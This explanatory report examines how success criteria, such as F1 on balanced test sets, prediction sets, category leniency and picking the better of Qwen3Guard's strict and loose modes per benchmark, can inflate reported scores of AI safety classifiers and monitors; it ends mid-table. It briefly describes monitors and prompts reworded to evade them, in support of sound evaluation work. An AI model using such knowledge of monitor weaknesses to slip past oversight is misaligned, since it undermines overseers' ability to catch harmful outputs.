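# How the choice of success criterion can inflate the reported performance of AI safety classifiers

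## What does a safety classifier's reported score measure?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, or a record of what an AI system did, as harmful or benign. The text may be a user's prompt or a model's answer, and the record may be a single action by an AI agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out a task. Developers also call these models guardrails or guard models. A monitor is a safety classifier, or a system of several, that checks an AI system while it is in use. Some monitors stop an exchange before the user sees the answer, while others rank stored conversations so that human reviewers read the worst first. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a monitor for the company's Claude models in which a probe that needs little compute checks the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

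Researchers and buyers compare classifiers by a few percentages, and often by only one. Each percentage depends on a success criterion, the rule that decides which outputs are scored as correct and which cases are counted. Two people can run the same classifier on the same conversations and correctly calculate very different percentages because they applied different criteria.

### From a score to a decision

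Many classifiers produce a score, which a threshold turns into a decision. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for reviewing logged conversations. It returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, such as fraud or self-harm. By default, it flags an item when the highest score reaches 0.5. Other guard models write a verdict in words. For most of these, Ovalle and colleagues computed a score from the probability the model assigned to a "violating" verdict compared with a "safe" one.

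With a higher threshold, a classifier flags fewer benign cases but misses more harmful ones. Each threshold therefore gives the classifier a miss rate (the share of harmful cases it fails to flag) and a false-alarm rate (the share of benign cases it flags). This pair of error rates is called the operating point.

Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 are benign, and the scores fall into three bands.

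| Score band (invented data) | Harmful | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 99 | 159 |
| Middle | 25 | 891 | 916 |
| Low | 15 | 8,910 | 8,925 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The operator can flag the high band alone, or the high and middle bands together. Either way, each conversation falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, harmful and flagged), false positives (FP, benign and flagged), false negatives (FN, harmful and not flagged) and true negatives (TN, benign and not flagged). The usual metrics are ratios calculated from the number of conversations in each group.

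| Metric | Formula | High band flagged | High and middle flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 60 / 100 = 60% | 85 / 100 = 85% |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 99 / 9,900 = 1.0% | 990 / 9,900 = 10.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 60 / 159 = 37.7% | 85 / 1,075 = 7.9% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 9,861 / 10,000 = 98.6% | 8,995 / 10,000 = 90.0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 120 / 259 = 46.3% | 170 / 1,175 = 14.5% |

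Accuracy is the least useful of the five measures here. Because 99% of the conversations are benign, a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.0% accurate, which is better than either real setting. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in tests of how well models foresee the risks of an agent's next steps. Accuracy stayed fairly high, but recall of the risky steps was weak.

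F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. It ignores true negatives, which fixes the problem with accuracy, but it still depends on how common harm is in the test set. If the invented classifier keeps the same error rates but the test set is half harmful and half benign, F1 becomes 74.5% for the high band alone and 87.2% for the two bands together. The looser setting now looks better, though it was far worse on the original traffic.

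Guardrail test sets are often close to that even mix. Ovalle and colleagues' own benchmark contains 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests. By contrast, *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guardrail for Taiwanese users, reports that 7.2% of its real-world data is unsafe. F1 on an evenly mixed test set is a poor indicator of precision on such traffic.

When few cases are harmful, a small number of extra errors can also change F1 substantially. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) used two different test programs to score their small Russian and English guard on 945 responses, of which 6.5% were harmful. One program recorded fifteen more false alarms and one more miss than the other, which lowered F1 from 0.756 to 0.671 but raised the false-alarm rate only from 2.6% to 4.3%.

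The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, does without a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold sweeps from strictest to loosest, and AUROC is the area beneath it:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ recall d(false-alarm rate)

*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) explains that the area under the ROC curve is also the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case ranks above a randomly drawn benign one. In the invented example, a harmful conversation in the high band outranks 99% of the benign ones and ties with 1%. Counting ties as half and weighting each band by its share of the harmful conversations gives 0.60 × 0.995 + 0.25 × 0.945 + 0.15 × 0.45, or about 0.90.

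That AUROC of 0.90 is the same whichever bands the operator flags, so a review team cannot use it to predict whether they will receive 159 conversations or 1,075. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a review of metrics, adds that AUROC can mislead when positives are rare, because the false-alarm rate is a share of all the negatives and even a low rate can mean many false alarms. For this reason, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports AUROC in a separate column from results at the operating threshold. It tests classifiers that stay fixed while the underlying model changes, and counts a classifier as damaged if its false-alarm rate at the old threshold at least doubles or falls to half or less.

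### Which metrics the guardrail papers report

F1 is usually the headline score. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports macro-averaged F1 on all its benchmarks and calls this the standard protocol. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) leads with its smaller model's average F1 of 90.9 across seven benchmarks, and also reports precision and recall. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) highlights an average F1 gain of 22%, but its gains on individual benchmarks range from 7.4% to 41.1%.

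*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 18 guardrails by F1 and discusses the two error rates only in its error analysis. Some models, such as the ShieldGemma series, mostly err by blocking safe content, while others, such as WildGuard, mostly err by letting unsafe content through. The F1 table does not show this difference, which an operator would want to know before choosing a guardrail.

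Other papers report additional measures. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) keeps F1 as its main metric but reports the miss rate separately, on the grounds that missing a harmful response is worse than raising a false alarm. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports precision, recall, F1 and both error rates. Developers with live traffic can also report how much of it their system refuses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic for an earlier system, and says that this rate and the computing power required limited the system's use. A refusal rate is close to the false-alarm rate only if nearly all the refused traffic was benign. In the invented example, flagging the high band stops 1.59% of all conversations but only 1.0% of the benign ones.

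Even "F1" can refer to different measures. Oblakov and colleagues use three versions and warn that they are not interchangeable. Their macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. On one test set it is 0.866, while F1 for the unsafe class alone is 0.852. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, macro-F1 means an average across benchmarks. On a test set with no benign cases, F1 does not measure false alarms, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. Oblakov and colleagues report recall on such sets, which at least makes the limitation clear.

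Ovalle and colleagues' results give the clearest example of two classifiers with similar F1 scores performing very differently under a limit on false alarms. On requests, Iris Content Guard has an F1 of 88.8% and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 88.5%. When each may flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris catches 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek catches 46.6%. Iris's developers ran this comparison on their own benchmark, and the gap nearly disappears when the limit is raised to 10%, where Iris catches 88.6% and DeepSeek 87.3%. Neither the F1 scores nor the 5% comparison is therefore enough to determine which classifier is better for requests, because that depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

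### Five choices inside a success criterion

A success criterion includes more than a metric. Before evaluators can count true positives, they must decide which outputs count as correct, which cases to include in the denominator, what unit to count, how many attempts to allow, and where to set the threshold.

A classifier with 14 categories can flag a fraud request as self-harm, so evaluators must decide whether a flag in the wrong category counts as correct. Iris catches 78.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit if any category counts, and 75.3% if the score for the labelled category must pass the threshold. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models must find the risky steps in an agent's record, reports a lenient score that ignores the type of risk and a strict one that requires the correct type. Another lenient rule would accept an output that names several labels, as long as the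 true one is among them.

The definition of harm can change a score much more. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected answers from 13 open models to five sets of prompts and had the automated judges of five benchmarks score every answer. Each judge is a safety classifier whose output becomes the safety score of the model under test. On one set of prompts, the share of the same answers judged unsafe ranged from about 97% under one judge to 12% under another. The first judge treats almost anything resembling an answer as unsafe, while the second requires specific harmful details. The two judges also run on different underlying models, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from the definition of harm and how much from the model applying it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ask evaluators to publish the whole scoring configuration,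 including the judge's version, its instructions, the threshold and the method of averaging.

A reported score also depends on which cases are counted. Guard models sometimes return no usable verdict. Ovalle and colleagues count that as an error, while Oblakov and colleagues grade each model only on the cases where it gave a usable verdict and list the missing verdicts separately. Excluding these cases helps a model that fails to return usable verdicts on hard inputs, because those inputs don't lower its score. Whether to count undecided cases matters on a larger scale when a classifier is allowed to decline to decide and leave a case to someone else.

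The choice of denominator alone can change a reported score. Zhao and colleagues tested agents on household tasks and counted the runs in which the agent was confirmed to have finished the task safely. For one agent, these runs made up 23.0% of all scored runs and 31.4% of the runs whose outcome could be determined.

Evaluators can also remove cases before scoring. Ovalle and colleagues dropped 16.0% of the requests in four public benchmarks because two AI judges agreed that the original label conflicted with Iris's policy. Iris's mean F1 rose from 0.816 to 0.941, and DeepSeek's from 0.770 to 0.940. The filtering is defensible because a classifier trained on one policy should not be penalized for disagreeing with another. But the judges were two of the models being compared, including DeepSeek. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge this and also report the unfiltered results.

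The unit of counting may be a message, a conversation or an agent's whole run. Ovalle and colleagues score each turn of a conversation separately. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for agents, counts whole runs and treats a run as flagged if the guardrail intervenes at any step. A single intervention therefore counts as a detection if the run is harmful and as a false alarm if it is benign. A false-alarm rate per turn is a different quantity from a false-alarm rate per run, though both have the same name.

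A classifier's score depends on how many attempts the attacker and the classifier each get. An attacker whose prompt fails can reword it and try again, and a classifier whose answers vary can run more than once. Most of the figures above are for one attempt. Oblakov and colleagues ran each guard once, on disguised prompts that they had fixed beforehand, and did not test attackers who adapt to the guard, so their recall figures cover only a first attempt.

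Evaluators set the threshold in several ways. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses 0.5 for every model because its development data contained no harmless rows. Tuning on that data would have lowered the threshold, raising recall but also adding an unmeasured number of false alarms. *Do Encoders Suffice?* picks the threshold on validation data and applies it to a separate test set. Ovalle and colleagues chose their thresholds for the 5% limit on the test items themselves, which could inflate the result. When they repeated the comparison with thresholds chosen on other items, no model's recall changed by more than 1.2 points.

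### What counts as inflation

None of these choices is wrong in itself, and there are good reasons for several of the lenient ones. A headline score is inflated when readers will take it to mean that the system performs better under the ordinary criterion than it does. Under that criterion, the system gives one verdict per case at the threshold in use, each verdict is either right or wrong, and every case counts once.

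A score can be inflated in this sense without anyone intending it. An evaluator may adopt a lenient rule for a sound purpose and explain it in an appendix, but others may still quote the score without the explanation. A score can also be unhelpful without being inflated. A reader learns almost nothing from the invented classifier's 98.6% accuracy, but that is its accuracy under the ordinary criterion. From here on, the classifier, its three bands and its 10,000 conversations stay the same, and only the scoring changes.

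## How does accepting more than one answer raise the score?

Many classifiers rank every label they can give from most to least likely. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the true label is among the k highest-ranked labels, so top-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy. The score cannot fall as k grows, because the top three labels include the top two, and any case that is correct at k = 2 is therefore also correct at k = 3.

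Some of the rise is due to chance. If there are m labels and each is equally likely to be the true one, any k of them include it with probability k/m. With 14 labels, random guessing scores 7.1% for one guess, 21.4% for three and 35.7% for five. A guesser can do better if some labels are more common. For example, if half of all prompts are safe, a list that always includes "safe" is right at least half the time.

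Accepting several answers barely raises the chance score when there are very many labels. Five different guesses among a thousand equally likely labels include the correct one only 0.5% of the time, so a high top-5 accuracy is evidence of a good ranking. Testers use a similar measure for biometric systems that return a list of candidates from a large database. But a safety classifier often has only two labels, and accepting both (k = 2) makes the chance score 2/2, or 100%.

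### Two labels for the uncertain cases

A classifier doesn't have to give the same number of answers every time. It can name one label when it is confident and several when it is not, and an evaluator can count this set-valued output as correct if the true label is in it. With two labels, the only set that hedges is {harmful, benign}. That answer is always correct and decides nothing, since an operator who receives it still doesn't know whether to block the conversation. (Guard models with a third label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", raise a related problem.)

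Suppose the invented classifier answers "harmful" for the high band, "benign" for the low band and {harmful, benign} for the middle band. The 25 harmful conversations in the middle band now count as caught, and the 891 benign ones there do not count as false alarms.

| Rule for the middle band | Recall | False-alarm rate | Undecided | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "benign" | 60% | 1.0% | 0% | 1.00 |
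| Answer "harmful" | 85% | 10.0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Answer with both labels | 85% | 1.0% | 9.16% | 1.09 |

The bottom row combines the better recall with the better false-alarm rate, which neither binary threshold achieves together. Its F1, calculated from the same counts, is 59.9%, compared with 46.3% and 14.5% for the two binary thresholds. This combination of recall and false-alarm rate lies above the classifier's ROC curve, although the classifier's ranking of the conversations has not changed.

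The last two columns show where the improvement came from. The classifier left 916 of 10,000 conversations undecided, so the mean set size is (10,000 + 916) / 10,000, or 1.09. Both figures look small because most conversations are benign and easy to classify, but the classifier left a quarter of the harmful ones undecided.

The top row of the table shows the system's real performance if the operator lets all undecided conversations through, and the middle row shows it if the operator blocks them all. The bottom row shows real performance only if somebody examines all 916 conversations and judges every one correctly.

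### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing such sets so that they contain the true label at a rate fixed in advance. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common "split" version, which works on top of any trained classifier:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. These are the calibration set.
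2. For each one, calculate how badly the true label fits. A simple score is S(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y for input x.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the n scores from low to high, and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. For a new case, output every label whose score is at most q.

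The resulting set C(X) satisfies

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where Y is the true label. The proof needs only that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Take 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, so that q is the 90th smallest score. Leaving ties aside, the score of the new case's true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. How good the classifier is doesn't enter into the argument. An attacker who writes new kinds of prompt after calibration does break the assumption, however, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

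In conformal prediction, researchers call the share of prediction sets that contain the true label "coverage". Researchers who study classifiers that may decline to answer use the same word for the share of cases the classifier answers, so "set coverage" is a less ambiguous name for the conformal measure.

The guarantee puts no limit on the size of the sets, so a method could achieve it trivially by outputting every label every time, as Hullman and colleagues note. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) tested automated checks of passport photos, with one classifier for each of 14 requirements, such as open eyes or no sunglasses. Each classifier labels a photo as compliant or as a violation. When they removed most of the classifiers' input features, the rate of wrongly flagged photos rose from 4.8%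 to 40.0%. Yet set coverage of the violations, with a target of 90%, rose slightly, from 90.2% to 93.6%, so a comparison by set coverage alone would have favored the much weaker classifiers. They stayed above the target by answering with both labels 55% of the time, instead of 4%.

### Coverage of the rare class

The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it has the same weakness as accuracy when harm is rare. Suppose the 10,000 conversations are the calibration set and the classifier's probability of harm in each band equals the share of harmful conversations in it, which is 37.7% in the high band, 2.7% in the middle band and 0.2% in the low band. With a 90% target, q is the 9,001st smallest score, which belongs to a benign conversation in the middle band. The low and middle bands then receive {benign}, and the high band receives an empty set because both labels score above q. On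 new traffic with the same mix, set coverage is 98.0%, which is above the target, but no harmful conversation gets a set containing "harmful".

An operator could still use those empty sets. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which applies conformal prediction to classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, treats an empty set as a sign that a case is too unusual for any of the classes. Sending the cases with empty sets to a reviewer would pick out exactly the high band here, but the 98.0% figure doesn't show that.

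The remedy is to calibrate each class separately, which the literature calls Mondrian conformal prediction. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the procedure for two labels. The calibration set is split by true label, each part supplies its own threshold, and a label enters the set if it passes the threshold for its class. The guarantee then holds within each class:

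P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α, for each label y

This guarantee is much better for a safety classifier, but meeting it can require more answers that contain both labels. In the invented example, a 90% target for both classes moves the threshold for "harmful" into the low band, so every set includes "harmful". The classifier then answers 98.4% of conversations with both labels. The increase is so large because the example has only three bands, and a finer score would make it smaller. If the developer sets targets of 84% for harmful conversations and 95% for benign ones, the procedure produces exactly the sets in the table above.

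Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova found the same weakness in trained classifiers. With one threshold for both classes, overall set coverage was about 90%, as guaranteed, but for photos that violated one of the requirements, it averaged only 37% over ten ways of splitting the data. Using a separate threshold for each class brought average coverage for violations to between 89% and 92% on every requirement. Their photos were synthetic. Most of their classifiers also had few violations to calibrate on, so results varied widely from one split to another.

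Even class-wise set coverage can overstate recall. In a comparison of several methods on the same photos, one method put the correct label in the set for 96% of violations, but it flagged only 89% of violations outright and gave the other covered violations both labels. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova also point out that with two labels, conformal methods are threshold rules. An ordinary rule that set aside low-confidence cases flagged 80.0% of violations outright and wrongly flagged 2.7% of compliant photos, while class-wise conformal prediction flagged 87.8% and 3.9%, with about a tenth of decisions left open in both cases. Conformal calibration is a principled way to place the thresholds, but it doesn't make the classifier better at telling the classes apart.

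### Conformal prediction in monitors

In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) applied prediction sets to monitoring language models. Their method suits a monitor that receives the true label only when it passes a prompt to a person or a stronger model. They trained a small classifier to sort prompts into 14 classes, one safe and 13 for different risks, and tested it on 6,404 prompts reworded to evade detection. Ordinary accuracy was 78.5% on plain prompts and 59.1% on the reworded ones.

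With one configuration, set coverage on the reworded prompts was 77.6%, but the average set contained 5.75 of the 14 labels. Quoting the coverage alone would make it look as if the method had won back nearly all the accuracy lost to the rewording. When the method could choose among 64 thresholds instead of eight, the average set shrank to 2.99 labels and set coverage fell to 72.1%. Skalse and colleagues report set size, which they call "inefficiency", alongside set coverage throughout. They also count every prompt passed on for labelling as a miss, which makes their scoring stricter than usual in that respect.

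Mean set size does not show how often a classifier fails to determine whether a prompt is safe. An operator can block a prompt if its set contains three kinds of harm, but a set of the same size that contains "safe" and two kinds of harm does not settle whether to block it. For a classifier with many harm categories, the share of sets that mix "safe" with a harm is probably more useful than mean set size.

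A developer can also calibrate on benign cases alone. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, did this for classifiers that detect phishing and spam emails. They compare each new email's score with the scores of n legitimate emails and calculate

p = (1 + number of legitimate emails scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

Flagging an email only when p ≤ 0.01 keeps the expected false-alarm rate at or below 1%, again assuming exchangeability, but it doesn't guarantee any level of recall. For Claude Sonnet 4, an older general-purpose model, conformal calibration cut false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8%, and recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o had given the emails only ten distinct scores, so the threshold had to move a long way to meet the target. Averaging three varied runs gave finer scores and raised recall to 73.2%. A fine-tuned BERT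 model, a much smaller classifier with more than a thousand distinct scores, lost almost no recall.

Bista and colleagues assign a different action to each range of p: clearing the email, sending it to an analyst, escalating it to a specialist or blocking it. Intermediate answers therefore have a clear use.

### Credit for the wrong category

A lenient criterion can also raise the score when a classifier has to name the kind of harm. Suppose the invented classifier names a category for each of the 60 harmful conversations in the high band and gets 45 right. Recall is 60% if any "unsafe" verdict counts and 45% if the category must match. If the classifier may name three categories, and the true one is among them for 54 conversations, recall is 54%. In the Iris results at the 5% false-alarm limit, accepting any category instead of requiring the right one raised recall by only 3.3 points, but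 the gap depends on the categories and will often be wider.

Llama Guard, a guard model that Meta released in 2023, is an early example of careful reporting on this point. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, set out three ways of scoring. For an overall score on tools that rate each category, they took the highest category score and did not check whether the category was right. For scores on a single category, they used two methods that treat other harms differently:

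- **One-versus-all:** a test of the fraud category, for example, treats every other conversation as a negative, including those with other harms.
- **One-versus-benign:** the same test drops conversations with other harms and keeps only the benign ones as negatives.

One-versus-benign is easier than one-versus-all because it leaves out other harms, and a threat is more likely than a recipe to be mistaken for fraud. Suppose a classifier flags 30 conversations as fraud, of which 12 are fraud, nine are other harms and nine are benign. Its precision is 12/30, or 40%, under one-versus-all and 12/21, or 57%, under one-versus-benign. Recall is the same under both.

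Inan and colleagues warned that the easier version "can produce optimistic results" because it may remove the hardest negatives. They used it only when testing competing moderation tools on categories those tools weren't built for, because there was no straightforward way to match the tools' fixed categories to the test set's. They tested Llama Guard on the harder version, so the leniency helped its competitors and, if anything, made Llama Guard's lead look smaller.

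On its developers' own prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 overall and between 0.692 and 0.944 on individual categories. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Choosing the wrong category explains only part of the difference, because the score expected from random guessing is also much lower for individual categories. Random guessing scores roughly the share of positives, and nearly half of the labelled prompts were unsafe, while only 1.2% concerned guns and illegal weapons.

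Requiring the exact category can also be unfair. When Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled, its category scores fell below its overall score, partly because OpenAI's labels separated hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, while Llama Guard's own categories do not. A model that correctly classifies such a message as unsafe but picks a neighbouring category has erred only in applying OpenAI's categories. That error matters little to a service that blocks all harmful requests in the same way, but a service that shows a helpline to users at risk of self-harm needs the right category.

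OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test with a strict success criterion. The two models read a written policy and judge text against it. In this test, they received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the labels for all the policies were right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. On OpenAI's public moderation dataset from 2022, each had an F1 of 82.9%. The two tests use different data and metrics, so the gap between 46.3% and 82.9% does not measure the effect of strictness.

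Some drop is still expected from arithmetic alone. If a classifier is right about each policy 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it is right about all seven policies only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the time. The passport study shows the same effect with prediction sets. The set for each requirement contained the true label for about 90% of photos, but all 14 sets did so for only 27%. Raising the target for each requirement increased that 27% to 91%, but it also left at least one requirement undecided on 96% or more of the photos. An all-or-nothing score is hard to interpret without the number of judgments it combines, just as a top-k score is hard to interpret without k and m.

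*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate score for each part of its guardrail's answer, which avoids a choice between strict and lenient scoring. The guardrail looks at an image and an action that a household robot proposes, such as watering a plant above a power strip. It judges whether the action is risky, names the type of risk and describes the hazard. On 329 real photographs, the larger version scored 54.3% on whether there was a risk, 50.3% on the type and 14.6% on the hazard. The type and hazard scores count only the risky scenes that the guardrail correctly flagged, so a model that flags few scenes can still score well on them. The 54.3% score is weak, because 179 of the 329 scenes were risky and a guardrail that flagged every scene would have scored 54.4%.

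Choi and colleagues also measured how useful partly correct answers were. In simulated household tasks, they gave the guardrails' answers to models that chose the robot's next action, then checked whether that action matched a human-written plan for removing the danger.

| Guardrail's answer at a risky step | Next action matched the safe plan |
|---|---|
| Type and hazard both right | 90.4% |
| Only the type wrong | 78.5% |
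| Only the hazard wrong | 58.6% |
| Both wrong | 28.4% |

A bare "risky" was not useful enough to earn full credit, but an answer that gave the wrong type was still useful enough to earn some. Some of the differences may be due to the difficulty of the scenes, because Choi and colleagues sorted the steps by how the guardrails performed instead of assigning right and wrong answers at random. Even so, these results are better evidence for how to weigh partial answers than an evaluator's intuition about which mistakes matter.

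### When a set is useful

A classifier can reasonably give more than one answer when a request is ambiguous, because a single label would hide the ambiguity. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from patients' photographs. A short list of possible conditions can draw the doctor's attention to a rare but dangerous one, or prompt the doctor to ask for more information. A reviewer of flagged conversations could use a list of possible harms in the same way.

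But the list has to be short, and somebody has to act on it. Hullman and colleagues add that a prediction set does not show which of its labels is more likely, whereas a well-calibrated probability does. This loss matters when there are only two labels. A reviewer who sees {harmful, benign} 916 times would be better off with the scores, which at least show which cases to check first.

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, deals with the missing link between sets and actions by setting two requirements. The sets must contain the true label often enough, and the rate of harmful actions among severe cases must also stay below a limit:

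P(harmful action | severe case) < δ

In the invented example, where the harmful action is letting a conversation through, this second rate is 40% if the operator lets undecided conversations pass and 15% if the operator holds them, but set coverage is the same in both cases.

An undecided answer also doesn't prove that a case is contested. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) compared a cheap commercial moderation model with human ratings of 142,658 online comments. The model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments on which people disagreed most, and it often assigned high confidence to its answers on sarcastic remarks that divided the raters. Purpose-built moderation models did better, so not all classifiers have this flaw. However, the cheap model's confidence was the better guide to which comments to send to a person to avoid serious mistakes.

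## What does a third label such as "controversial" do to a benchmark average?

Some guard models have a third label that, much like the answer {harmful, benign}, leaves the decision to somebody else. To compute an F1 score, an evaluator must then count that label as either safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard, a family of open guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, labels each prompt or response as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the F1 score in both modes for every benchmark, so anyone can check how much its averages depend on the mode.

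### Building the middle label

The Qwen team defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context, or on which different applications may disagree. Such examples were scarce in the training data of about 1.19 million samples, so the team created the label from the behavior of its own models. It had noticed that the mix of classes in the training data changes a model's tolerance. After training on a larger share of safe examples, a model let through borderline cases that it had flagged after training on an even mix. The team used this effect as follows:

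1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train models on half A with two different mixes of safe and unsafe samples, so that one kind flags readily (strict) and the other flags rarely (loose).
3. Label half B with both. Samples on which the predictions conflict become "controversial".
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then served as a teacher to correct errors in the labels. (The description contradicts itself on one point. The strict model supposedly saw extra safe samples, which by the team's own observation should have made it more permissive.)

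The label therefore marks samples on which differently trained versions of one classifier disagree. A sample can be controversial even if people and written policies agree about it. In the invented example, the closest equivalent is the middle band, since strict mode flags the high and middle bands and loose mode flags only the high band. The two modes work like two thresholds, with higher recall and more false alarms in strict mode.

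### One average from two modes

On English prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model (8B parameters) has a published average F1 of 90.0, compared with 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. Qwen3Guard's average uses whichever mode, strict or loose, scored better on each benchmark, according to a note under the table. The strict and loose averages in the bottom row were calculated for this report from the published scores.

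| English prompts, F1 | Strict | Loose | Better mode | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
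| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

Qwen3Guard is slightly behind PolyGuard when all seven benchmarks use the same mode, whether loose or strict. Its three-point lead appears only when the first two benchmarks use loose mode and the other five use strict mode.

The size of the gain follows from a simple identity. If s and l are the strict and loose scores on a benchmark, then

max(s, l) = (s + l)/2 + |s − l|/2

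so the better-mode average equals the midpoint of the two fixed averages plus half the mean gap between the modes. Here the midpoint is 86.3 and the mean gap is 7.5 points, half of which is 3.7. A model gains more from this rule the more its two modes differ, whether or not it is good at telling harmful prompts from benign ones.

The same thing happens with the smaller models. The 4B model's published average is 89.3, but its fixed averages are 85.6 (strict) and 86.2 (loose). For the 0.6B model, the figures are 88.1, 84.7 and 84.6. All three sizes beat PolyGuard on the published average, and none does in a fixed mode. (The 4B model's strict score on WildGuardTest is 85.6 in one table and 88.4 in another, but the higher figure would only raise its strict average to 86.0.)

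Most of the 8B model's other leads are more robust. In the table below, the fixed-mode averages are again this report's own calculations, and the last column gives the best result from another developer's model.

| Qwen3Guard 8B, average F1 | Strict | Loose | Published | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| English responses | 83.6 | 82.4 | 83.9 | 79.9 |
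| Chinese prompts | 81.5 | 78.6 | 85.1 | 68.4 |
| Chinese responses | 85.9 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 63.0 |
| Multilingual prompts (RTP-LX) | 85.0 | 48.8 | 85.0 | 80.9 |
| Multilingual responses (PolyGuard) | 77.2 | 77.5 | 77.6 | 74.0 |

On English responses, choosing the better mode adds only 0.3 points to the strict average. Qwen3Guard leads in both modes there and on the two Chinese sets, although each Chinese set includes a test of politically sensitive content that the Qwen team built. On the multilingual prompts, strict mode scored higher in every language, so the published figure is the strict average. An operator running loose mode on those prompts would get 48.8, far below the best rival.

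### The Qwen team's defence

The Qwen team switched modes because benchmarks follow different safety policies, so a model with a single boundary between safe and unsafe will be too strict for some and too permissive for others. WildGuard-7B, a competing model, has an F1 of 89.4 on Aegis and 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation, and the team's precision and recall plots show that it flags too much on OpenAI Moderation. A low score may therefore reflect a different definition of harm more than poor detection. Counting controversial cases as unsafe fits Aegis's stricter policy, while counting them as safe fits OpenAI Moderation's more permissive guidelines.

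The team also explains why the modes differ more on prompts than on responses. Some benchmark designers accept a borderline prompt because the model may still answer it safely, an approach the team calls "trust-but-verify", while others want to stop the prompt before it reaches the model. A finished response leaves less room for that disagreement.

On this view, a deployer would do what the evaluators did, because the severity levels exist so that each application can enforce them according to its own tolerance for risk. A permissive service would run loose mode and a strict service would run strict mode, so the average of their results would describe how well the model serves both.

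To support the argument, the team ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. The team compared 4B models trained with and without the controversial label, before the teacher model's corrections. The averages here are calculated from the seven published prompt scores.

| 4B model, English prompts | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Average of all seven |
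|---|---|---|---|---|
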